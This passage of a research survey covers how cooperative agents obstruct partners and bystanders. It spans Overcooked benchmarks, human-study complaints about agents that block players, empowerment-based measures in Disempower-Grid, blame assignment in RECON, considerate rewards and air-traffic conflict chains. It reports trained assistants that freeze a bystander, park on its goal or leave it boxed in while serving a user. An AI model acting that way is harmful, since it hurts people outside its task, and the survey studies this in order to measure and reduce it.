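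Training with both practice partners and copies of itself matters most for the cook's performance. It learns too few habits without practice partners. If it doesn't train with copies of itself, it does no better with strangers on Coordination Ring than the independent learners did, perhaps because it never settles on a stable way of working. Too much blocking also hurts performance. Blocking one state at a time usually worked best, although blocking two worked better on Coordination Ring.

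Kang and colleagues describe predicting the partner's actions as a smaller, complementary improvement. That description fits the results on Counter Circuit, but on Coordination Ring, removing the prediction lowers the average score from 316 to 193, with large differences between runs. The drop makes sense in a narrow ring, where a cook benefits from knowing which way its partner is about to turn.

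The researchers chose SBC's penalty strength and number of blocked states separately for each layout, using experiments that included cross-play scores, which probably inflates its results slightly. But SBC also had the highest average score when they paired each method's cooks with partners trained by the other methods, so its success does not depend on partners having had the same kind of training. On a separate task, in which four agents must each cover a different goal, independent learners scored 990 in self-play and 77 in cross-play, while SBC scored 982 and 957.

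### Does Overcooked really test coordination?

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, argue that the original game tests coordination poorly. They attribute most failures with unfamiliar partners to a cook reaching a situation it never met in training, which can happen even when the two cooks' conventions are compatible.

They illustrate the difference with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other, and Bob guesses the animal from the bulb. Any button works, so Alice and Bob don't need to agree on one. But if Alice always presses the same button in training, Bob learns only about its two bulbs and fails with a partner that prefers another button.

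Gessler and colleagues tested this in the kitchen by pairing separately trained agents, saving every tenth state of their games, and starting further training from those states. Each agent still trained only with copies of itself. The table gives the scores in the three layouts where separately trained agents had done badly together.

| Layout | Ordinary self-play / cross-play | With saved starting states, self-play / cross-play |
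|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 200 / 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 184 / 140 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 269 / 198 |

The argument is convincing for Forced Coordination, where the gap almost disappears. It is weaker for Coordination Ring, where the score with strangers doubles but the gap only shrinks from 118 to 71 points. The experiment also doesn't fully separate the two explanations, because the saved states come from games between mismatched partners and can include two cooks facing each other on the ring. Training from such a state may teach a cook how to resolve a clash of conventions as well as how to act in an unfamiliar situation.

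When a human player put plates on several counters, Gessler and colleagues saw trained agents stand still in corners or repeatedly pick up an onion and put it down. An agent that stops in a narrow kitchen because the situation is unfamiliar may obstruct its partner as much as one that keeps going the wrong way, but the remedies differ. Broader training can help the agent that stops, while the other has to identify what its partner is doing and adapt.

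Zhang and colleagues partly answer this by showing that agents trained on many layouts can still form incompatible conventions. They still use the original kitchens, and name newer benchmarks such as OvercookedV2 as a further test. But their partner cooks came to prefer different directions around the ring despite training on many generated kitchens. In a simpler task, where two agents had to meet at the same one of two goals, agents trained on many layouts coped well with new goal positions but did worse with new partners. When both the goal positions and the partners were new, these agents scored about half as much as agents that had also trained with varied partners.

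OvercookedV2 makes the problem harder by limiting how far each cook can see and adding several recipes. In some kitchens, only one cook can see which recipe to make and has to communicate it, for example by placing an ingredient on a counter. In one simple kitchen of this kind, agents averaged 154 in self-play and −55 in cross-play (some mistakes lose points). Saved starting states raised the cross-play score only to −17, and none of the methods tested solved the new kitchens. These kitchens are better for testing communication than for studying obstruction, because a low score mostly reflects a misunderstood recipe rather than whether the cooks can get past each other.

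### Tests with fixed partners

Cross-play scores are hard to compare between methods because each method also produces the unfamiliar partners its agents are tested with. A benchmark can avoid this by testing all agents with the same partners. Melting Pot 2.0, a set of multi-agent tests that Agapiou and colleagues released in 2022, includes versions of the Overcooked kitchens with ready-made partners that the tested agents do not meet in training. Some partners are skilled, some are clumsy and some do nothing useful. In certain kitchens, the partner cooks independently and relies on others to get out of its way, which tests almost directly whether an agent yields.

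Tomilin and colleagues trained an agent with eight fixed partners in turn, including one that only handled onions, one that only handled plates, one that moved at random and one that never moved. On Coordination Ring, the agent learned to work well with each partner after 100 million steps of practice with it. Without protection against forgetting, its performance with a partner collapsed almost as soon as training with the next one began. An agent can therefore learn to work around a partner that is always in the way, but far too slowly to help a person it has just started working with.

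Other methods adapt during play. In *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games*, Mahlau, Schubert and Rosenhahn (2024) describe a method that estimates from a partner's moves how rationally it is acting, then chooses the response that suits that level. They report a 37.6% improvement over the previous best result in Overcooked in tests with a program trained to imitate human players. Because the estimate is a single number, it can distinguish a skilled partner from a clumsy one, but it could be the same for two equally skilled cooks who go round the ring in opposite directions.

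In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that takes its last five games with a partner as input and predicts the best response to that partner's habits. They tested it by switching partners without warning. One partner earned extra reward for staying on the same cell, another lost reward for doing so, and a third avoided picking up dishes. CooT took one to six games to recover, 3.7 on average. This is much faster than retraining, but a person would still notice a partner that kept getting in the way for six games.

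### Collisions and ratings in studies with people

Kang and colleagues had 40 participants play one-minute games with seven kinds of agent in all five kitchens, without knowing which agent they had. SBC scored highest in every kitchen and had the fewest collisions (blocked attempts to move) per delivery. After each game, participants rated the statement "The AI partner and I coordinated well as a team" from 1 to 7, and SBC received the highest ratings.

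Collisions per delivery is the most direct measure of obstruction in these studies, but it also falls when a team makes more deliveries. SBC and its human partners averaged 2.9 deliveries per game, compared with 1.2 for independent learners. If both had six collisions per game, SBC would score about 2.1 and the independent learners 5.0. SBC's lower score therefore does not by itself show that people bumped into the SBC agent less often.

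The collision count also leaves out delays to players who give way early. A player who sees the agent standing in front of the pot and waits, or walks around the other side of the ring, loses time without making a blocked move. A collision also doesn't show who was at fault, since both cooks wanted the same cell.

The 36 participants in the CooT study played only on Coordination Ring, with eight games in a row alongside each of four agents. These included a behaviour cloning agent, which imitates recorded play, and MEP and HSP agents, which train with varied partners. MEP's training partners differ in their actions, while HSP's differ in their hidden preferences.

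| Agent | Average score with artificial partners | Average score with people | Collaboration rating | Adaptivity rating | Participants who chose it as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 26.2 | 51.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 5 |
| MEP | 40.3 | 53.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 8 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 40.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 5 |
| CooT | 38.3 | 63.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 18 |

Results with artificial partners poorly predicted results with people. HSP had the highest average with artificial partners, barely ahead of MEP and CooT, but the lowest with people.

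In written comments, participants complained that all four agents blocked them, including CooT, the favourite partner. One wrote that CooT often stood in the way and that the two of them would stare at each other for a long time. Another said that it pursued its own purpose and refused to back off. A third found that it blocked the way at first but improved with practice. Roughly six participants made such complaints about CooT, about as many as for MEP, the runner-up, compared with eight or nine for each of the other two agents. People therefore seem to have preferred CooT to MEP for reasons other than less obstruction.

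Wang and colleagues used a language model to sort the comments and then checked the results by hand. They counted 13 negative comments about CooT, 11 about MEP, 19 about behaviour cloning and 21 about HSP. They told the model to ignore a negative comment if it also mentioned improvement. This makes sense for judging the final state of a partnership, but it removes some complaints about early blocking and favours agents that adapt.

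Zhang and colleagues asked about the problem more directly, having 73 participants play with six agents in the Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit kitchens and rate each agent on adaptability, frustration and interference. The researchers' own method, which trains an agent with varied partners in varied kitchens, had the highest game scores and the lowest ratings for frustration and interference. These ratings can capture obstruction experienced by a player who waited and never bumped into anyone. But a single rating for a whole game can't show which action caused the trouble, how long it lasted or whether the player had got used to it by the end.

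Collision counts and ratings don't measure how many soups the blocked player would have made if the agent had behaved differently. Measuring that requires rerunning the game from the same starting point, which is easy with two artificial cooks, but a person remembers the first run and may play differently in the second.

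## Experiments that measure what the obstructed agent loses

A team's score depends only on the jobs that its members attempt. Suppose one robot parks in a doorway while a teammate works in the room behind it. If all the teammate's current jobs are in that room, it finishes them on time, and neither its reward nor the team's changes. But it can no longer reach the rest of the building, and this will not affect the score until a job comes up there. To detect such losses, researchers need to measure what an agent could do as well as what it did.

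### Empowerment

Empowerment is a measure of how much control an agent has over its own future. It is the mutual information between the agent's actions, A, and a later state, S′:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A).

H is entropy, or uncertainty measured in bits. H(S′) is the uncertainty about where the agent will end up, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains for an observer who knows the agent's actions. The standard introduction, *Empowerment* (2013), takes both quantities from communication theory and treats the link between actions and later observations as a channel with limited capacity.

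*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that, if nothing random happens, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes an agent can bring about. Suppose two agents are in separate locked rooms of four cells each, and only one has a key. The agent without a key can reach four cells, so its empowerment is log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2 bits. If the key gives the other agent access to four more cells, its empowerment is log<sub>2</sub> 8 = 3 bits. Losing the key would reduce that agent's empowerment by 1 bit, even if it had no plans to leave.

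Counting reachable cells can miss an agent's loss of control. If a teammate keeps pushing the agent into one of the eight cells at random, the agent still visits all eight, but its own actions don't affect where it ends up, so its empowerment is zero. Yang and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer empowerment to measures based only on which states remain reachable.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) distinguishes potential empowerment, the most control an agent could exert from a given state, from effective empowerment, the control its policy actually exerts. The two can differ greatly. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same result. The agent can choose between two outcomes, so its potential empowerment is 1 bit. If it picks actions uniformly at random, the mutual information between its actions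 and their results is less than a tenth of a bit. A measure of effective empowerment based on random actions can therefore give little weight to an agent's only way out of a room.

In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) extended empowerment to several agents by treating the others' actions as noise that weakens an agent's control. They simulated two motorised pendulums with an elastic tendon between their tips. When each maximised its own empowerment and one was much stronger, the stronger one tended to hold itself upright and restrain the weaker one through the tendon. When one pendulum instead maximised its partner's empowerment, the partner could get upright with a motor that had previously been too weak to do so.

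### An assistant, its user and a bystander

Yang and colleagues measured how much empowerment bystanders lose in a test suite called Disempower-Grid. It puts an assistant, its user and a bystander on a 5×5 grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each follow a path planner to their own goals. Each earns 1 point for reaching a goal and then gets a new goal. Only the assistant learns, over episodes of 50 steps. In one version its reward is the user's empowerment, and in the other it infers the user's goal and is rewarded for helping the user reach it. Neither reward includes the bystander.

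Let J<sub>B</sub>(π) be the bystander's empowerment, looking three steps ahead, added up over an episode in which the assistant follows policy π. Later steps count for slightly less. The disempowerment caused by a trained assistant is

D<sub>B</sub> = J<sub>B</sub>(π<sub>ref</sub>) − J<sub>B</sub>(π<sub>A</sub>),

where π<sub>A</sub> is the trained policy and π<sub>ref</sub> is a reference assistant that acts at random. The assistant disempowers the bystander if D<sub>B</sub> is positive.

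The published estimation procedure is cruder than this definition. It tries each possible first action by the bystander while the other two agents move at random, then has all three agents move at random for two more steps and compares where the bystander ends up. The estimate therefore reflects the situation the assistant has created, but not what the trained assistant would do next. If the assistant is about to step in front of the bystander, the estimate doesn't reflect this until the assistant has moved.

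Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when disempowerment must occur. They call an action a local trade-off if, compared with the reference assistant, it raises the user's long-run empowerment by at least δ<sub>U</sub> and lowers the bystander's by at least δ<sub>B</sub>, where both numbers are positive. Let η measure how much more often the trained assistant chooses such actions than the reference would, added up over the states it visits. Let ε<sub>out</sub> be the most the bystander can gain from all other differences between the two assistants. Then

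if η × δ<sub>B</sub> > ε<sub>out</sub>, D<sub>B</sub> > 0.

For example, if η is 4 and δ<sub>B</sub> is 0.2, the bystander loses at least 0.8 from the trade-offs, so gains of 0.5 elsewhere cannot make up the loss. One special case is closing a bottleneck, which shrinks the set of cells the bystander can reach. The theorem is mostly bookkeeping, because finding ε<sub>out</sub> requires measuring how the bystander fares anyway. But it shows that for the bystander to lose overall, the map must offer opportunities for harm and the assistant must take them often enough.

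The researchers generated 100 random layouts for each of four levels of ability. The table gives the percentage of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for helping with the inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
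| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The choice of reward made a statistically significant difference only for the two more capable assistants. When the reward was the user's empowerment, more ability led to less harm, with the rate falling from 56% to 31% once the assistant could move boxes from anywhere. Yang and colleagues suggest that such an assistant has more ways to help the user and so is less likely to hinder the bystander by accident.

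The rates don't measure how much the bystanders lost, since any positive D<sub>B</sub> meets the definition. Even an assistant with no systematic effect could have a positive D<sub>B</sub> in many layouts by chance, so 27% or 43% is weaker evidence of harm than 96%. The layouts are also unusual because the program that generates them puts boxes around the user at the start, which gives the assistant a reason to move boxes on a very small map.

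### Four ways of getting in the way

Yang and colleagues looked at sample runs from the layouts with the most disempowerment in each condition, so these are extreme cases. The assistant that could push boxes but not pull them back moved some towards the bystander's goal, then stood on that goal for the rest of the episode. It did this only when its reward was the user's empowerment. A path-finding agent does the same when it stops where a teammate needs to go.

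The assistant that could also pull boxes arranged them into a narrow passage and stood in it until the user came that way. The assistant did not know the bystander's goal. The results varied widely between training runs, so this behaviour did not develop in every run.

In the third condition, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box in place. The user's goal never appeared in that corner, so the assistant would have gained nothing by moving it. It is unclear how this layout arose, because the published generator rejects maps on which the bystander cannot reach its first goal.

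The fourth assistant repeatedly froze the bystander when it tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues think the assistant pursuing the inferred goal treated the bystander's movements as noise and learned to remove that noise. The assistant rewarded for the user's empowerment had less incentive to do this, because its calculation already assumed the bystander moved at random.

### Including the bystander in the reward

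A simple remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the two empowerments, J<sub>U</sub> + J<sub>B</sub>. The idea comes from *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020), which reports higher average returns in cooperative tasks when agents receive empowerment as an additional reward.

Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 other layouts, in which an agent had to pick up a key before its goal would count. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander earned more points and the user earned fewer, so the joint reward shifts part of the loss to the person the assistant is supposed to serve. Equal weights are also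 arbitrary, and with several bystanders the assistant would need to know what actions each of them can take.

The bystander is not a teammate, so the assistant gets no reward for its success, whereas a shared reward would give the assistant some reason to get out of its way. The rates in the table therefore don't measure how often teammates obstruct each other. The method of measurement still applies to teams, because it needs only two versions of one agent's behaviour and a record of what another agent could do under each. The physical forms of obstruction also apply, since a box in a passage blocks a teammate just as it blocks a stranger. The third case is relevant too, because a shared reward gives an agent no reason to free a trapped teammate if the team can do its current jobs without that teammate.

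### Harm that no single robot causes

Three robots carrying large shelves through a narrow corridor can stop people from getting in, even if one robot alone would bother nobody. Before 2024, most work on side effects considered a single agent. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) listed groups of agents as an open problem, partly because credit assignment is difficult.

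Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, give each robot two objectives in strict order. It must first do its assigned task well, and only then reduce side effects. Their method, RECON, has four steps:

1. Each robot plans its own task and ignores side effects.
2. A central monitor, which already knows which situations are harmful, calculates a joint penalty for the combined plans.
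3. A second component divides the penalty between the robots.
4. Each robot plans again, using its share of the penalty to choose between plans that are good enough for its task.

The third step compares the actual situation with others that the robot could have brought about. These differ only in features that matter for the harm and that the robot controls, such as the size of the shelf it carries. Let R be the actual joint penalty, R<sub>i</sub> the lowest penalty that robot i could have achieved in this way, and R<sub>max</sub> the largest possible penalty. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

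b<sub>i</sub> = ½ × (R<sub>max</sub> + R − R<sub>i</sub>)

blame of robot i = R × b<sub>i</sub> / (sum of b over all robots).

Suppose robots A and B carry large shelves through a corridor and C carries a small one. The penalty is 6 out of a maximum of 10, and there would be no penalty if only one shelf were large. A and B could each have reduced the penalty by 6, so each has b = 8. C could not have reduced it, so C has b = 5. A and B each receive a blame of 2.3, and C receives 1.4.

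C therefore receives almost a quarter of the penalty, although it could have done nothing to prevent it. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) compares methods from cooperative game theory for assigning blame. One property it considers is inspired by the legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. RECON's formula fits poorly with that principle. In practice the effect may be small, because the robots with the most blame change their plans first.

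Rustagi and Saisubramanian simulated underwater robots near coral, cooks near rubbish bins, and warehouse robots in corridors, with up to 100 robots. With half the robots replanning, RECON reduced the penalty more than difference rewards did. Some harm remained even when every robot replanned, because the robots put completing the task ahead of avoiding harm. They also ran a delivery task with two small TurtleBot robots, on a map where the robots could not avoid every harmful situation.

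| Method | Share of harmful situations encountered |
|---|---|
| No attention to side effects | 40.3% |
| Difference reward | 38.9% |
| Considerate reward | 46.8% |
| RECON, with learning from counterfactual cases | 10.3% |

The reduction is large, but the test had only two robots on one map. The designer also chose the number that represents harm, and nobody measured how long a worker waited outside a corridor. The model assumes that each robot's movements depend only on its own state and actions, so robots in it cannot block each other. It covers harm to people outside the team and would need to be extended to cover a queue of robots.

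### Rewards that include other agents' returns

The considerate reward in that comparison is an adaptation of a 2021 proposal by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, who described the agent that keeps a tool for its whole shift. When agents act at the same time, the considerate agent's reward at each step is

α<sub>1</sub> × its own reward + α<sub>2</sub> × the other agent's expected reward.

The weights are called caring coefficients. If the other agents act after it, the agent instead receives a share of their expected future return when its own task ends.

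In one experiment, two agents each had to make a box in a factory they needed a key to enter, and there was only one key. Each step carried a 1-point penalty, and the second agent lost another 100 points if it was left without the key. The second agent followed a fixed routine, and α<sub>1</sub> was 1.

| Weight on the other agent, α<sub>2</sub> | What the considerate agent does | Its return | Other agent's return | Total |
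|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the other agent 90, so it returns the key once α<sub>2</sub> exceeds 1/90. When α<sub>2</sub> is above 1, the agent gives up 8 points so that the other can gain 8, which doesn't help the team. In a version where the second agent arrived later, a high weight made the first agent carry extra materials to the factory, even though the second would have lost no more points by fetching them itself.

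Trying to help one agent can also create an obstacle for another. In another example, the considerate agent gives a weight of 10 to a garden owner and 1 to a third agent. It builds a fence to protect the flowers, losing 50 points, and the third agent then has to take a longer route.

The main practical difficulty is that the agent needs to know what the others value. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues assume that the agent has a set of possible reward or value functions with a probability for each, but do not explain how to obtain a realistic set. Different agents' rewards may also be on different scales. In the example with the key, a failure penalty of 10 instead of 100 would change the weight at which the agent starts returning the key.

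*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) restates the proposal using a robot chef in a shared student kitchen, but reports no new experiments. It also describes a version that rewards the agent for leaving others able to start the skills they are likely to need, such as cooking a meal. This partly avoids the problem of scale.

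In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, the agent estimates another's situation from its own experience, so it doesn't need a list of other agents' values. In one test, a person is trapped in a vat and the agent can free them only by breaking it. When the vat stood on the agent's shortest route, an agent with only its task reward broke it and freed the person in 98.7% of episodes. Adding a penalty for side effects reduced this to 0.3%, because the agent usually left the vat intact. Adding a reward for the other's situation raised it to 99.8%. A general penalty for changing the environment can thus leave someone trapped. The agent's estimate works here because the agent can get stuck in a vat too, and it would be less reliable for a partner with different needs.

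More recent work on teams uses similar comparisons for training. *MAGIC* (2026) replaces one agent's action with an alternative, predicts the teammates' future states in both cases, and rewards the agent for the difference. The difference could be help or obstruction, so the method adjusts it according to whether the action was good for the team's reward. This is useful for learning a task, but the method could still miss options that teammates lose without affecting the team's reward. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) divides an action's effect on the team's outcome among the agents and has the same limitation.

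### Comparing the measures at a doorway

In the earlier example of teammate C in the room, suppose robots A and B have both parked in the doorway. Within the time considered, C can reach four cells in the room, plus four outside it if the doorway is open. C's current job is in the room. Its next job has a 75% chance of also being in the room, in which case it takes 3 steps. Otherwise, the job is outside and takes 5 steps through the doorway or 21 by another exit.

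The next job takes 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 5 = 3.5 steps on average when the doorway is open and 7.5 when it is blocked. Suppose also that the designer has set a penalty of 6 for a blocked doorway, and that RECON treats standing in the doorway as something each robot controls.

The two robots may stand side by side in a doorway two cells wide, where C can get out if either one leaves, or one behind the other in a doorway one cell wide, where both have to leave. For each robot, the table compares parking with driving clear while the other robot stays.

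| Measure | C's loss | Attributed to each robot, side by side | Attributed to each robot, one behind the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return from the current job | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Expected length of the next job | 4 steps | 4 steps | 0 |
| Penalty divided by blame | 6 points | 3 points | 3 points |

Changing one robot at a time counts the loss twice when the robots are side by side. It misses the loss when one is behind the other, as does the blocking penalty in path finding. RECON's shares always add up to the penalty. The feature of its formula that assigns blame to an innocent robot also lets it detect a blockage that neither robot could clear alone. However, it would have detected nothing if the designer had not anticipated the doorway.

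Computing empowerment requires neither such a list nor knowledge of C's goals, but it counts options nobody wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example with four possible goals and three time steps. One robot policy lets a person flip any one of seven useless switches, or none, at each step, but blocks every goal. The person can produce 8<sup>3</sup> = 512 different sequences, which is 9 bits. Another policy freezes the switches and lets the person reach any of the goals, which allows only 13 sequences, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment would choose the first policy.

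Their example uses potential empowerment over whole sequences of states. Yang and colleagues' estimate would give different numbers, but the objection applies to both. In 1,000 random environments where every outcome was a possible goal, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared empowerment with a score based on how attainable the goals were. The two rankings agreed only moderately, with an average rank correlation of 0.58.

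### Does the baseline decide the result?

The doorway figures use a baseline in which the robot drives clear. As with the robot parked in the aisle, a different baseline would give a different loss, and the loss would be zero if the robot stayed put in the baseline too. One could therefore object that these measures only reflect the researcher's choice of baseline. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a test environment for side effects, comes close to conceding this when it says that "Every baseline has its disadvantage".

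The objection is right about whether a behaviour counts as harm, because that depends on the assistant used for comparison. Yang and colleagues' third assistant disempowers the trapped bystander when compared with a random assistant, which would sometimes move the box by accident. Compared with an assistant that does nothing, it causes no loss by leaving the box in place. The random assistant's behaviour also depends on its abilities. If it can freeze the bystander, it sometimes will, which makes it easier for a trained assistant to look harmless. This may explain part of the drop from 31% to 27%.

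For comparing two trained assistants in the same layout, however, the reference makes no difference. It contributes the same amount to both scores, so it cancels:

D<sub>B</sub>(π<sub>1</sub>) − D<sub>B</sub>(π<sub>2</sub>) = J<sub>B</sub>(π<sub>2</sub>) − J<sub>B</sub>(π<sub>1</sub>).

The assistant that leaves the bystander with more empowerment gets the better score with every reference except stepwise baselines, which change with the agent's own position.

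RECON's baseline is the best each robot could have done, so it depends on which features the designer says a robot controls. If the designer had left out shelf size in the corridor example, A, B and C would each have received 2 points of blame.

The basic considerate reward has no baseline, because it only adds the others' expected returns. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also propose a variant that penalises the agent for leaving others worse off than at the start, but does not reward it for leaving them better off. Under that variant, a robot has no incentive to clear a doorway that was already blocked when it arrived. Baselines that compare the whole environment with its starting state are worse, because they lead an agent to interfere with changes it did not cause, as *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* and *Low impact agency* (2023) both describe. In a team,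 those changes could include a teammate's work.

Even without a baseline, the considerate reward depends on its weights and on the assumed future jobs. If C's next job were outside the room with probability 5% instead of 25%, the expected delay would fall from 4 steps to 0.8, while the loss of empowerment would still be 1 bit. A warehouse operator with good order records can estimate that probability, so expected delay is more useful there. Empowerment is more useful when the blocked agent is a person or another company's robot whose goals the designer doesn't know.

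## Simulated traffic: avoiding one conflict and causing another

An aircraft that turns to avoid a collision with another can endanger a third. Air traffic researchers have studied this risk for more than twenty years, mostly in simulation, and have developed terms and measures for it.

### Secondary conflicts and the domino effect

In air traffic control, a conflict is a prediction that two aircraft will come closer than the permitted minimum distance if they carry on as they are. If they do come that close, they have lost separation. A near mid-air collision is a more serious breach, in which the aircraft come much closer.

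In *Automated Conflict Resolution for Air Traffic Control*, Erzberger calls the original problem the primary conflict and distinguishes two kinds of secondary conflict. A downstream conflict lies further along the path the aircraft was already flying. The other kind appears only on the new path, because the manoeuvre was designed to solve the primary conflict alone. Erzberger's program, which uses no learning, therefore checks each trial manoeuvre against all other aircraft and tries a different manoeuvre if it finds a conflict. In his simulations, the new path had to stay clear for 12 minutes. A longer period would catch more secondary conflicts but make an efficient path harder to find.

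Secondary conflicts can spread from aircraft to aircraft in a domino effect. Sunil, Maas and colleagues (2016), in *The Relationship Between Traffic Stability and Capacity for Decentralized Airspace*, use a measure called the domino effect parameter:

DEP = (conflicts with avoidance / conflicts without avoidance) − 1.

Suppose a simulator runs the same traffic twice. With avoidance switched off, it counts 40 conflicts. With avoidance on, 30 of these still arise and the aircraft resolve them. The other 10 never arise because an earlier manoeuvre moved one of the aircraft. However, 18 new conflicts appear. The total is 48, so the DEP is 48/40 − 1 = 0.2.

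The DEP is a net figure. If avoidance removed 20 conflicts and created 12, the DEP would be −0.2, which looks like an improvement despite the 12 new conflicts. The baseline is traffic in which no aircraft avoids another, so the DEP can only be measured in simulation.

Let E be the average number of new conflicts that each manoeuvre creates. One original conflict then leads to 1 + E + E² + … = 1 / (1 − E) conflicts in total, which is 2 when E is 0.5 and 10 when E is 0.9. When E reaches 1, the chain never ends. Sunil and colleagues' model multiplies this total by two other factors: the change in total flight time and the change in how likely two aircraft are to conflict. The second can be below 1, because some avoidance rules spread aircraft out like charged particles repelling each other. In their group's simulations, the DEP was negative over a range of densities and became positive only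 in extremely dense traffic. The model was unfinished, so its predictions about density are hypotheses.

Chain reactions also stay limited in some idealised traffic. *Stability of Spatially Distributed, Intersecting Aircraft Flows Under Sequential Conflict Resolution Schemes* considers two endless streams of aircraft that cross at the same altitude. Each aircraft shifts sideways once, on entering the area, by the smallest distance that avoids conflict with the aircraft already inside. If the streams are narrow and cross at a right angle, no aircraft has to shift by more than √2 times the required separation, or about 7 nautical miles for a separation of 5. The aircraft often follow gaps opened by earlier ones. But the rules exclude much of the problem, because an aircraft never has to move again after its first shift.

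Without such an order, aircraft may keep undoing each other's solutions. *Decentralized Air Traffic Management for Advanced Air Mobility* (2021) describes livelocks, in which a chain of manoeuvres returns the traffic to its starting arrangement and the cycle repeats until something disturbs it.

### Aircraft that learn to keep apart

In *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance*, Brittain, Yang and Wei (2020) trained simulated airliners on fixed routes that cross. Every aircraft runs a copy of the same policy and chooses every 12 seconds whether to slow down, hold its speed or speed up. When two aircraft come within 3 nautical miles of each other, both lose a point and the others lose nothing. An aircraft can therefore cause a conflict between two others without losing a point. For example, if A slows down, B behind it may have to slow down too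 and then come too close to C at the next crossing.

The policy nevertheless worked well in the researchers' tests. They ran 200 episodes with 30 aircraft in each of three sectors, and an average of at least 29.99 aircraft got through without losing separation. With random speed changes, the averages were between 10 and 18. The policy did equally well with 100 aircraft, but they entered at the same rate, so the test was longer but no more crowded.

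The drones in *Multi-UAV Conflict Resolution with Graph Convolutional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) steer instead of changing speed. Groups of three, and later four, learned to turn mostly left. This separates two drones that meet head-on or cross, but it doesn't immediately help when one is overtaking another. A drone might still keep turning left then, because turning right could create a worse conflict with a third drone. After training, groups of three lost their 240-metre separation less than once per episode on average, and groups of four about once. The simulation contained no other traffic, so it did not test whether these turns would endanger anyone outside the group.

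In *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that learned policies tend to settle on one manoeuvre and do badly when something rules it out. They call this a decision deadlock, although it concerns a single agent's choices. Their policy keeps several good options open among 27 combinations of heading, speed and altitude changes. In the densest traffic it succeeded 94.1% of the time, with about 59% fewer near collisions than the next-best method. They attribute this to the wider choice of manoeuvres, but they also credit the same 59% reduction to a training schedule that gradually increases the traffic, so it is unclear how much the wider choice contributed.

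A policy can also overfit to one airspace. Aziz and Wei (2026), in *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*, point out that a policy trained in moderate traffic may be unsafe in dense traffic and needlessly cautious in light traffic. They trained their policy on generated sectors with varied crossing angles and traffic densities. The simplest version of their network performed better than deeper ones and had a near-collision rate close to zero, both on fixed routes and in open airspace.

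### Tracing a new conflict to the action behind it

Learned policies of this kind don't show which earlier action led to a conflict. A program that plans explicitly can look it up. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, describe one called Agent Mallard. It is not a multi-agent learner: a single program with hand-written rules plans for every aircraft in a sector, and none of them learns anything. It works as follows:

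1. A simulator runs all the flight plans up to an hour ahead, with variations in wind, pilot response and radio contact.
2. Mallard takes the earliest predicted conflict and traces each aircraft's path back to the planned action in force at that point, such as following the centre line of a route.
3. It replaces that action with a standard manoeuvre, for example moving both aircraft to parallel lanes, and leaves the rest of their plans alone.
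4. It simulates the whole sector again. If a conflict remains or a new one has appeared, Mallard repeats the process for that one. If three changes in a row don't produce a safe plan, it undoes the latest and tries a different manoeuvre.

After moving an aircraft to the right, Mallard cannot move it back to the left until the danger has passed. This prevents the repeating cycles described above. If no combination works, Mallard sends the two aircraft to unoccupied altitudes and alerts a human controller.

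The trace finds the action in each of the two plans that directly caused a conflict. It doesn't measure how much each aircraft contributed, and in a long chain of conflicts, the manoeuvre that started it stays in place unless the search reaches it. Kent and colleagues have tested the program on only a few simple training scenarios for controllers, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works on long chains.

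### When safety constraints contradict each other

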